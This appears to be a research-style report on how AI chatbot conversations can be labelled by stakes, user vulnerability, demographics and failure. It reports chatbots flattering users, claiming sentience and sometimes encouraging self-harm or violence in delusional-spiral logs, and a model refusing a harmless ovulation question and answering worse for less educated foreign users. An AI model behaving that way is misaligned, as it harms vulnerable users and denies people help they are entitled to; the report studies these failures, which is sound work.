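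The observed change in behaviour is also small compared with the possible change in severity. If errors do harm only when people use the output unchanged, a fall in unchanged use from 21% to 13% would reduce the harm by 38%. In the invented figures for emails and court papers at the start of this report, the average loss was 1,500 times larger for court papers. A 38% reduction would barely offset that difference.

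### Why health ranks low

Personal health and lifestyle guidance scores below creative content, even though health can involve permanent injury or death. This is partly because the rubric's examples come almost entirely from organisations. Its levels of visibility run from personal notes to a team and then to clients or the public. Its examples of high impact are a compliance error, a security vulnerability and an error in a public contract. Shao and colleagues mention safety when they describe the rubric in their paper, but the prompt they gave Claude contains nothing about health or physical safety.

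The prompt doesn't strictly require a low score for private harm. If someone privately asks how much of a painkiller they can take, the risk includes liver damage, which is irreversible, and the prompt counts anything irreversible as high-stakes. But the definition of "ephemeral" includes tasks that affect only the user, as this one does. A careful labeller might therefore put the question in the top tier, while a more literal one might put it in the bottom tier.

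The ephemeral example from WildChat shows how much a stakes label can depend on interpretation. The user asks for help with "reality shifting", an online practice in which people try to experience another reality, and wants to be knocked unconscious at the start of the journey. Shao and colleagues treat the conversation as private fictional brainstorming, which is probably right. But if the user sincerely believed in the other reality, or planned to lose consciousness to reach it, the conversation could be dangerous to the user even if it affected no one else.

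The "not applicable" label may exclude even more health conversations from the index. "Is this chest pain serious?" has no deliverable, so it could be left out, while a request for a weekly workout plan would be counted. An index of 1.19 might then mostly reflect conversations about meal plans and exercise routines. The study's published counts include how often pairs of labels occur together, so anyone could check how many health conversations are missing for this reason, but not how many of those were serious.

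Health may also rank low because many health conversations are trivial. The domain includes lifestyle advice, and a disappointing smoothie recipe has no lasting consequences. The low index is therefore a reasonable description of the average health conversation, but it is not a good reason to check health conversations less.

Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment far more often in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in those about software. This is nearly the reverse of Shao and colleagues' ranking by task criticality, which places software above health and lifestyle. The two studies draw the boundaries between subjects differently, but the results probably differ mainly because Sharma and colleagues looked at effects on the user's own judgement, while Shao and colleagues looked mostly at effects on organisations and outsiders. Shao and colleagues'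 choice makes sense for a study of work, which is what they set out to do.

### Treating whole subjects as high-stakes

A simpler approach is to treat everything about health, law or money as high-stakes. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* describes finance and health as high-stakes domains and analyses about 43,100 finance conversations and 41,500 health conversations, together roughly a fifth of all those donated by its 2,626 volunteers. Most volunteers had at least one conversation about finance (1,745), and most had at least one about health (1,558).

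A rule based on subject has the advantage that models label subjects fairly well. It would also include the question about chest pain, whether or not the user wanted a document. But it gives the same label to very different conversations.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides the best evidence of that variety. It examined 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. About 3,400 conversations were high-risk, and their share ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

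The rate was 8–12% for general health information and 33–48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition. General information was the most common kind of request in every country, at 28–49% of health conversations. A rule that covers all health conversations therefore includes many with fairly low risk.

A narrower rule could cover only questions about symptoms and conditions. These make up roughly 30% of health conversations, and the published ranges imply that they contain 40% to 70% of the high-risk ones. This rule would save a lot of checking, but it could miss more than half of the high-risk conversations. A model that labels the purpose of a question can also be wrong, and some people phrase personal worries as general questions.

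These ratings measure how safe the answer was, not how high the stakes were. A good answer to someone who may be having a heart attack would be rated safe even though the stakes are high. The roughly 12,100 conversations that Gemini didn't rate as high-risk are therefore not all low-stakes. The figures are also risk estimates made by a language model rather than a doctor, and they don't count actual injuries.

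Subject rules also miss dangers in subjects they don't list. A rule for finance and health would miss the tenant, because the summons is a legal matter. Adding law would cover the tenant, but the rule would still miss someone who asks how to wire an oven or how to leave a violent partner.

### Rules based on possible harm

Another option is to ask directly whether someone could get badly hurt. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful requests, prompts a model to answer yes or no to whether a conversation is high-stakes. A conversation is high-stakes if it involves advice that could significantly affect health, physical safety or survival. Legal status, substantial financial risk, security threats and life-altering outcomes also count.

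This definition includes harm to the user alone and advice without a document, so it would cover both the tenant's simple question about the deadline and the painkiller question. But it is probably too broad, because the model should answer no only if the conversation is clearly low-risk, hypothetical, recreational or informational and has no plausible route to significant harm. A labeller who looks hard enough can find such a route even in a question about ladders. The prompt also counts attempts to misuse the AI, which are a separate problem from failures that hurt the user. And because there are only two answers, a sore ankle that might be broken could get the same label as an overdose.

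Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, use a much stricter definition. They built a browser extension that checks ChatGPT's and Claude's answers and warns users about possible problems. A problem counts as high-risk only if it poses an "immediate and material threat" to the user or other people, and otherwise as low-risk. In a two-week trial with 45 people, the extension checked 6,674 answers and found problems in 2,908, but only 208 of those detections, or about 7%, were high-risk.

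This rule covers private harm and produces a short list, but the word "immediate" could exclude harm that takes weeks to happen. The tenant has ten days to answer the summons and might not lose the home for months. The extension has a separate category for relying on an AI's medical or legal judgement where mistakes could affect someone's wellbeing or rights. It might well flag the letter, but perhaps only as low-risk.

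Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, has extra requirements for uses that pose "an elevated risk of harm to individuals". That wording is more useful for finding harmful failures than the task-criticality rubric because it focuses on the people who could be hurt. But a policy like this sets out which uses need safeguards and doesn't rank individual conversations.

The table shows how the definitions might apply to six invented requests. The labels are guesses based on each definition's wording. Elangovan and colleagues rate problems in answers, so the last column assumes the assistant gave a wrong answer.

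| Request | Task criticality | Health, law or finance | Yes-or-no question | Immediate threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reply to a court summons | High-stakes | Yes | Yes | Probably low |
| How long do I have to answer a summons? | Perhaps not applicable | Yes | Yes | Probably low |
| How much of this painkiller can I take? | Not applicable or uncertain | Yes | Yes | High |
| What do kidneys do? | Not applicable | Yes | No | Low |
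| How do I wire an oven? | Not applicable or uncertain | No | Yes | High |
| Tell a client about our new logo | Consequential | No | No | Low |

Task criticality misses or gives an unclear rating to three of the requests that could seriously hurt the user, and it puts a harmless client email in its second-highest tier. The subject rule wrongly includes the question about kidneys and misses the one about the oven. The yes-or-no question does best on these six requests, but they are easy cases, and its answers don't show which of the four serious requests to check first.

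A better scheme would probably rate possible harm to the user and possible harm to others separately, each on a scale with several levels, and use the higher rating. It would also rate questions that don't ask for a document. The examples in the prompt should include injuries, lost homes and drained savings as well as compliance errors. Someone would still have to test whether people agree on the ratings. They may agree less about harm to the user, because the consequences often depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned.

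### Exposure to harm

A stakes label describes what could happen if the assistant fails, so it is a rough substitute for severity in the expected-harm identity. The failure rate has to come from another source because the label doesn't measure how often the assistant fails.

For example, suppose one assistant gets 1% of high-stakes legal letters wrong and another gets 10% wrong. If both receive the same mix of requests, they have the same Task Criticality Index, but the second does about ten times as much harm through those letters. The index can also rise while harm falls. If an assistant becomes much more reliable, people may start to trust it with contracts as well as birthday invitations, which will raise its index. A company that tried to lower the index would discourage people from using the assistant for things it does well.

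Stakes are still a good way to decide where to look for failures. The high-stakes tier contains about 8% of all conversations, so if every harmful failure were in that tier, its failure rate would be 12.7 times the overall rate. The equivalent limit for practical guidance, one of OpenAI's broad groups, was 3.6. In that best case, about 55% of the hypothetical labeller's alarms in the high-stakes tier would be real, compared with 9% across all traffic. Each dangerous answer about a painkiller that Claude labels "ephemeral" or "not applicable" lowers the 55% figure, and a reviewer who checks only the high-stakes tier would miss it.

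## Classifying by the user's situation, compared with demographics

A stakes label describes the task, but the same answer to the same question can help one person and harm another. One of the invented users in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of advice about health and money, is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. She asks how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The assistant recommends a calorie deficit, weighing in once or twice a week, and smaller portions if the weight doesn't fall. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could push her into a relapse. The assistant also advises people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only in the last line of its answer.

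The advice is dangerous because she has anorexia. A label for her situation would record that if she mentioned it, whereas a demographic label would record only her age and sex.

### Rating the same answers twice

*Safe for Whom?* measured how much such circumstances matter. The researchers put everyday questions about health and finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated each answer once without knowing who had asked, and again with the profiles of invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. This table averages the results for the three assistants:

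| What the judge knew | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The judge's instructions build in some of these differences by letting it subtract a point for a user with many constraints and add one for a user with strong resources. That rule could account for about half of the drop for highly vulnerable users and all of the rise for the least vulnerable. The researchers also didn't compare the ratings with those of human experts.

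One of the researchers' examples suggests that the judge can be too harsh. A gig worker who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on a credit card asks what to do with a small inheritance. The assistant suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides, and the researchers object that his card charges far more interest than the account pays. But at 20% on the card and 4% on the savings, a month's delay costs him about $47, and the assistant recommends paying off high-interest debt as the next step. The anorexia case is more convincing than this one or the average scores, because it is easy to see how the advice would do serious harm.

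The researchers then added up to five facts about the user, such as income or illness, to each question to test whether users could protect themselves by saying more. The judge's rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating it gave without the full profile. The study's summary says the added facts made no significant difference, but its results show a clear, if partial, improvement.

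The girl's original question contained no personal details. A labeller that read the transcript would see an ordinary question about dieting and have no reason to flag it. Situation labels therefore cover only people who disclose their circumstances, and a low count doesn't mean that few vulnerable people use the assistant.

### What a situation label records

Sharma and colleagues provide the most developed set of situation labels. Alongside disempowerment potential, they rated 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 on four "amplifying factors". These are conditions that do no harm themselves but may make harm more likely. Each has four levels, from none to severe:

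| Factor | Moderate | Severe | Conversations at either level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Acute distress, major disruption or impaired judgement | Acute crisis or danger to the user's safety | 31,222 (2.1%) |
| Attachment | The assistant replaces human relationships | The user's identity depends on it | 4,150 (0.3%) |
| Reliance | The user struggles to cope without the assistant | The user can't get through the day without it | 3,850 (0.3%) |
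| Authority projection | The user regularly trusts the assistant's judgement above their own | The user submits to it as to a master or god | 539 (0.04%) |

The percentages are calculated from the number of conversations that Clio clustered, so they may be slightly low. Severe vulnerability alone appeared in about one conversation in 300.

The tenant with the court summons would probably count as moderately vulnerable, because they mentioned losing their job and sleeping badly. If they had pasted in the summons and asked for a reply without mentioning either, the rating might have been "none", even though the wrong deadline would have been just as dangerous.

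Isolation counts towards vulnerability here and has no separate scale. It matters because an isolated user has nobody to notice a mistake. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter came from users whose other support had collapsed, because they either had nobody or had rejected the help available.

Labels should also record how a conversation develops. Sharma and colleagues recorded whether the potential for harm grew or stayed level. It usually grew in conversations that could distort the user's view of reality, because users asked the assistant to confirm a belief, got confirmation and then built on it. It mostly stayed level when users asked for moral verdicts or handed over decisions. A labeller that reads only the start of a conversation could therefore miss the most serious part of a growing delusion.

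### Behaviour, impact and context

A situation label doesn't show whether the assistant failed, since someone in a crisis may get excellent help. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to connect situation and failure. It describes each case by what the AI did (behaviour), how that affected the user (impact) and what circumstances shaped the effect (context). In the diet example, the AI advises a user recovering from anorexia (context) to restrict food and track weight (behaviour), and the user relapses (impact). The same advice might not harm a user in a different context.

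The researchers built the model from a survey of 283 people between July and September 2024. Most came through a website that pays people to test products, which screened for adults in the United States who had experience of mental health problems and had suffered a negative psychological effect from using a chatbot. Participants described 297 incidents. The researchers analysed 290 of them, sorted these into 19 behaviours, 21 impacts and 15 contexts, then checked the categories in workshops with seven people who also had experience of mental health problems.

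About half of the incidents interfered with daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34.1% of cases, a few weeks in 27.6%, and up to a year or more in 7.6%. More than half of the incidents began with someone looking for advice.

The categories allow 5,985 combinations of behaviour, impact and context, so most can't have appeared among the 290 incidents. The model works well as a checklist for reviewing conversations, but it doesn't show which combinations are the most dangerous. The survey also can't show how common such harm is, because the screening was meant to exclude people who hadn't experienced any.

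Impact is also the hardest of the three to label from logs, because the transcript usually ends before the impact occurs. A company could label behaviour and context from the logs, then ask a sample of users about the impact.

### Do these factors predict harm?

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential mostly rose with each of the four factors, most clearly with vulnerability and reliance. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs that the harm had actually happened were also more common at higher levels of each factor, especially attachment and authority projection.

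Some of these links follow from the definitions. A user shows severe reliance if they can't function without the assistant, and severe potential for distorted actions if they hand it many decisions across their life, which is nearly the same behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave both ratings from the same transcript, so one impression could influence both. Vulnerability is a fairer test, because losing a job or a parent is clearly different from letting an assistant make decisions.

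The evidence for the labels' accuracy is also weaker than it sounds. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but on a four-level scale, a labeller that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on every conversation that people rated none, mild or moderate. The second-largest group under the authority label included conversations in which the user played the master and the assistant the servant, the opposite of what the label is meant to identify.

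In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people rating conversations had changed or had become more willing to talk about their problems. Any company that tracks a situation label over time will have the same difficulty. If an assistant becomes more sympathetic, users may disclose more, and it will look as if the assistant attracts more people in trouble.

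The ratings were a poor warning of harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They gave lower ratings than average when the transcript showed that they had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

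*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studied cases of reported harm instead of ordinary use. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and the chatbot build up a false belief together. The researchers collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Some answered a public survey between September 2025 and January 2026, some came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, eight that weren't in English, and some they couldn't process.

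The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read the logs and developed 28 labels covering flattery, friendship or romance, delusions, mental health, and thoughts of suicide or violence. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the labels to each message.

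Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot flattered or echoed them in more than 70% of its messages, gave their ideas grand significance in 37.5%, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

The chatbot's most serious failures were in its responses to crises. In the 69 messages that people had confirmed as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the 82 confirmed cases. The paper gives this figure as 17% in one place, probably by mistake, since 17% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence.

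Messages with romantic interest came before much longer exchanges. On average, more than twice as many messages followed them as followed other messages, after the researchers allowed for how far through the conversation each message came. This may sound as if romance kept people talking, but the calculation can't show that. If a conversation has *N* messages and one of them comes a fraction *p* of the way through, then the number remaining is:

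messages remaining = *N* × (1 − *p*)

Once *p* is held constant, only *N* can vary, so the result mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The researchers accept both that romance may prolong a conversation and that people may become attached after talking for a long time.

Conversation length is still a useful warning sign, whichever explanation is right. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI said it was working on stronger safeguards for long conversations, among other improvements. By October 2025, it estimated that its newest models behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long, difficult test conversations.

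### What a sample recruited for harm cannot show

The researchers chose only people who had experienced a delusional spiral, so the 19 logs can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen. There was also no comparison group, so it's unclear which behaviours set these conversations apart. For example, more than 70% of messages contained flattery, but nobody can tell how much of that is specific to spirals.

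A behaviour that appears in every harmful case can still be a poor predictor of harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 goes through a spiral, and the chatbot claims to have feelings in all of those cases. If it makes that claim to 1% of all users, 1% of the people who hear it go through a spiral, but if it makes the claim to 20% of all users, only 0.05% of them do. The 19 logs are consistent with both assumptions.

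With a random sample, Sharma and colleagues can estimate how common a pattern is among Claude users, but they see each conversation separately and rarely learn what happened next. The recruited logs cover many conversations per person, and journalists confirmed some of the events described in them. Researchers could use the recruited logs to identify patterns, then count them in a random sample.

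### How many users show signs of crisis

The percentages below are OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT as a whole, published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The technology newsletter Platformer converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
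|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. These figures cover people who showed signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many may have had the problem before they used ChatGPT.

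A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed suicidal intent every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing a monthly or yearly figure.

OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can change these numbers considerably, and says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It doesn't say how many flagged users were false alarms, but with signs this rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases.

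These percentages aren't comparable with the one in 300 Claude conversations that showed severe vulnerability. Anthropic counted conversations and included crises such as abuse, while OpenAI counted users and used narrower categories. The difference is not evidence that either assistant has more users in distress.

OpenAI also had clinicians rate more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. So even when a label correctly identifies someone in crisis, judging whether the assistant failed them is a separate and difficult step.

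### Changing the user's name

Demographic breakdowns are useful for a different problem, the possible unequal treatment of people who ask for the same thing. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested for this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They had six models answer the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations for users with different names. The names suggested a man or a woman, and an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White user. Because the message stayed the same, any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the name.

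Single pairs of answers can mislead, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o compare many pairs without knowing which answer went to which user, and calculated:

net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half of the time for everyone, then in a quarter of the pairs of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering. The reverse happens in another quarter, so the net rate, which is the difference between these shares, is zero. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the shares are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

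Across random English conversations, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. But when users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality. GPT-4o's ratings matched people's well for gender stereotypes (correlation of 0.86) but poorly for stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34), so the results for race are less certain.

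This is good evidence that names made little difference to the quality of these models' answers. It doesn't show that all groups got equally good help, because people also differ in what they ask and how they word it. In Suh and Chang's experiment with simulated users, the way people explained a maths problem changed the success rate almost threefold. The name test deliberately removes such differences, so if older people or recent immigrants word their questions in ways that confuse an assistant, the test won't detect the problem.

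### Describing the user as less educated

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave models much more information about the user. They put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,000 were about science and 817 about common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country. One of their experiments gave these percentages of correct answers:

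| Description of the user | GPT-4, science | Claude Opus, science | Claude Opus, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 78.2 |
| United States, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 76.5 |
| United States, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.1 |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, though it did worse for less educated users in some of the other experiments. Claude Opus did much worse for the less educated Iranian. Neither nationality nor limited education alone had nearly as large an effect, so comparing only countries or only education levels would have understated the problem.

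Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. In one case it wouldn't tell a user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs because of who the user appeared to be, although it answered the same question correctly for everyone else.

The experiment probably exaggerates what real users would experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures. In one, a Russian villager introduces himself in broken English and talks about fishing and his old car. Some of Claude's worst answers are in the same voice, with remarks about life "in my village", which suggests that it was role-playing the person in the biography. Such answers are still useless, but they aren't quite the same as looking down on the user.

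Irrelevant text may also have confused the models. Llama 3, a much smaller model, fell from 88.7% to 67.4% on science questions when the user was a highly educated American. It scored higher, at 74.3%, when the user was a less educated American, which prejudice against less educated people can't explain. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results show a kind of failure worth testing for, but they don't show how today's assistants behave.

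### What each kind of label misses

Unequal treatment can be invisible in a situation label. In this invented example, an assistant helps tenants who are facing eviction:

| | Share of tenants | Wrong deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 80% | 5% |
| Less fluent | 20% | 20% |
| All tenants | 100% | 8% |

A label for people facing eviction would show a failure rate of 8%, but not that one group gets wrong deadlines four times as often as the other. The company might then fix a legal error that affects everyone when the main problem is that the assistant misreads imperfect English.

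Demographic groups, like broad topics, are usually too large to help much with finding rare harm. If women have half of an assistant's conversations, the rate of harmful failures in those conversations can be at most twice the overall rate. Severe vulnerability appears in about one conversation in 300. If only a tenth of all harmful failures happened in conversations with severely vulnerable people, the rate there would be 30 times the overall rate. Nobody has measured the real share, and it could be less than a tenth, since the tenant's letter and many other dangerous answers involve people who are not in severe crisis.

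*Safe for Whom?* also found that people consider circumstances more relevant than most demographic traits. Professionals ranked 14 facts about a user by how much each mattered for safe advice, and other people ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention each one. For all four financial subjects, both groups put income, debt and savings in the top three. For health, they mostly chose illness or disability, age and family situation. Ethnicity, religion and education never ranked in the top five.

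These are opinions about what an assistant needs to know to give safe advice, and the professionals hardly agreed with one another about advice on drinking and other risky habits. Ethnicity could rank last among the things an assistant needs to know and still affect how well it treats someone.

Age is a demographic trait, but it can also change which answer is safe, for example when a child asks about the dose of a medicine. A scheme could record being under 18 as part of the user's situation without trying to estimate everyone's age.

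### Missing data and the cost of guessing

Logs rarely contain enough information for a demographic breakdown. People seldom state their age or ethnicity when they ask about a rash. Eloundou and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats in 2024. Even in the study of delusional spirals, where people handed over their private conversations, only four of the 19 participants gave demographic information, partly because the support group removed identifying details before it passed on its members' logs.

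A company could have a model guess these traits from names or writing style, but wrong guesses hide real differences. For two groups of equal size, if the guess is wrong for a fraction *e* of each group:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*e*)

If an assistant fails 5% of one group and 10% of the other, and a fifth of the guesses about which group each user belongs to are wrong, the measured rates are 6% and 9%. The gap shrinks from five points to three. If half of the guesses are wrong, the gap disappears.

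Guessing a user's demographics also creates a record of something they chose not to share. A leaked guess about someone's religion or ethnicity could put them in danger, even if it was wrong. Asking volunteers for their age, sex and education is more accurate and less intrusive, but volunteers may differ from other users.

Situation labels mostly rely on information the user did share, but it can be even more sensitive. A list of users who had discussed suicide, debt or a violent partner could harm them at work or in a custody case, or help the partner find them. These users shared the information to get help, and may not expect the company to add it to a database.

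The risk depends on what the company does with the label. To count how many conversations involve severe distress, it can label them, keep the totals and delete the individual labels. To protect someone during a conversation, it has to label that person's chat while they are using it, as OpenAI does when it moves sensitive conversations to a safer model.

Memory features, which carry facts about a user from one chat to the next, make both kinds of information more important. If the assistant remembered that the girl was recovering from anorexia, it could avoid giving her a weight-loss plan. But it might also remember that another user left school early, and give that person worse answers. Eloundou and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in one model, where harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile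 the user had written.

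## Recognising that a conversation failed

Labels for task, topic, stakes and situation show which conversations could go badly, but not which ones did. A company might know that its assistant answered 500 requests about court papers last month without knowing whether ten or a hundred of the answers were wrong. To find out, it has to label each conversation by whether the assistant failed, then count the failures in each category.

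The count depends on the signal that the company uses to recognise failures. If there are no false alarms:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures that the signal detects

That share can differ a lot between slices. In this invented example, an assistant fails equally often at two tasks, and the company relies on complaints:

| | Coding | Legal letters |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 15% | 15% |
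| Failures that users complain about | 60% | 10% |
| Failure rate measured from complaints | 9% | 1.5% |

A company that judged its assistant by user complaints would conclude that it is six times worse at coding. Programmers complain because they can see that the code won't run, but a tenant whose letter says thirty days instead of ten thanks the assistant and leaves without noticing the mistake.

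### Ratings and follow-up messages

The easiest signal to collect is a user rating, such as a thumbs up or stars, but ratings come mostly from people with strong feelings. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for cooking and DIY, and found that the ratings clustered around 1 and 5. People who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, and people who never started one gave 3.05. Ratings therefore partly measure whether the user got something done, so the tenant might have rated the conversation highly just because it produced a finished letter.

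A company can also infer satisfaction from the user's next message. OpenAI did this in its 2025 study of consumer accounts, *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*, a classifier used the next message to label each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, Good interactions were more than four times as common as Bad ones. The ratio was highest for self-expression, at 7 to 1, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

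The classifier would probably label the tenant's conversation Good because the user thanked the assistant. The high ratio for self-expression is poor evidence that those conversations are safe. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Technical help may score low partly because users can see when a fix hasn't worked.

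According to a passage quoted in National Review, the study also found that requests for information or advice scored higher than other messages, both on the classifier and in direct user feedback. This agreement suggests that the classifier detects some of what users feel. It doesn't show that the answers were right, because people who ask a question often can't check the answer.

Follow-up messages are a weak guide even to the user's feelings. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages came straight after such an answer. The researchers tested how well several models could identify those messages, scoring each model by the share of its picks that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing would score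 17.8%, and the best model scored about 33%. One small model scored 33% when given only the user's message and 32% when given only the assistant's previous answer, so the user's reaction added almost nothing. The dataset is small, but it suggests that people often don't express their dissatisfaction.

When people do react, they mostly ask for changes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Praise was rare, and some of it went to models that had complied with requests they should have refused. Negative feedback ranged from "that's wrong" to a request for a label on a chart's axis, so a count of it mixes serious errors with ordinary revisions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model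 from 2024, was also poor at detecting feedback automatically. It found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any.

### How Potts and Sudhof labelled failures

Potts and Sudhof looked for failures whether or not the user reacted. Their 100,000 English conversations came from WildChat-1M and involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The labelling had two stages:

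1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the transcript and tagged it with any of 63 signals. Fifty of these describe the assistant, such as a factual error or a contradiction, and 13 describe the user, such as frustration or a repeated request.
2. Opus then read a short report of the signals, which showed where the three models agreed, but it didn't read the transcript. It decided whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the user had reacted, and which types of invisible failure were present.

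To choose this method, Potts and Sudhof had Opus and GPT-5.4 label 10,000 conversations in three ways and compared the results using kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

| What the models read before the final label | Kappa for failure | Agreement on failure | Kappa for type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report of signals | 0.84 | 94% | 0.81 |
| Only the transcript | 0.62 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.77 | 91% | 0.68 |

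They chose the report alone because it gave the highest agreement, but agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. Two models that read the same short report will tend to reach the same conclusion, even if the report is wrong. The models disagree mostly in the first stage, when they read the conversation itself. Kappa there was only 0.49 for factual errors, 0.46 for false confidence and 0.20 for silent assumptions, and these are the signals that matter most for the tenant's letter.

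Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 transcripts by hand while developing the categories, but they report no measure of how well the final labels match human judgement. They point out that thoroughly checking even one transcript can take extensive research. Their labels are therefore best treated as a capable model's estimates of where something went wrong.

### The results and the eight types

Opus found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations, or about 63%:

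| Failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user didn't react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof write that a system that looks only for overt signals, such as complaints and corrections, would catch 12% of the failures Opus found. A fairer figure is 21%, which includes the mixed cases, because users reacted in those too.

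They sort invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can have several:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | The assistant competently answers a different request from the one the user meant |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting the assistant, which keeps giving much the same answer |
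| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without saying so |
| Partial recovery | Someone notices the problem, but the user gets only part of what they needed |
| Mystery failure | The user didn't get what they needed, and none of the other types explains why |

The tenant's conversation is a confidence trap because the letter states the wrong deadline as fact and the tenant accepts it. Opus could apply that label only if the first-stage models had detected that the letter and the summons give different deadlines, because the final decision depends on their report.

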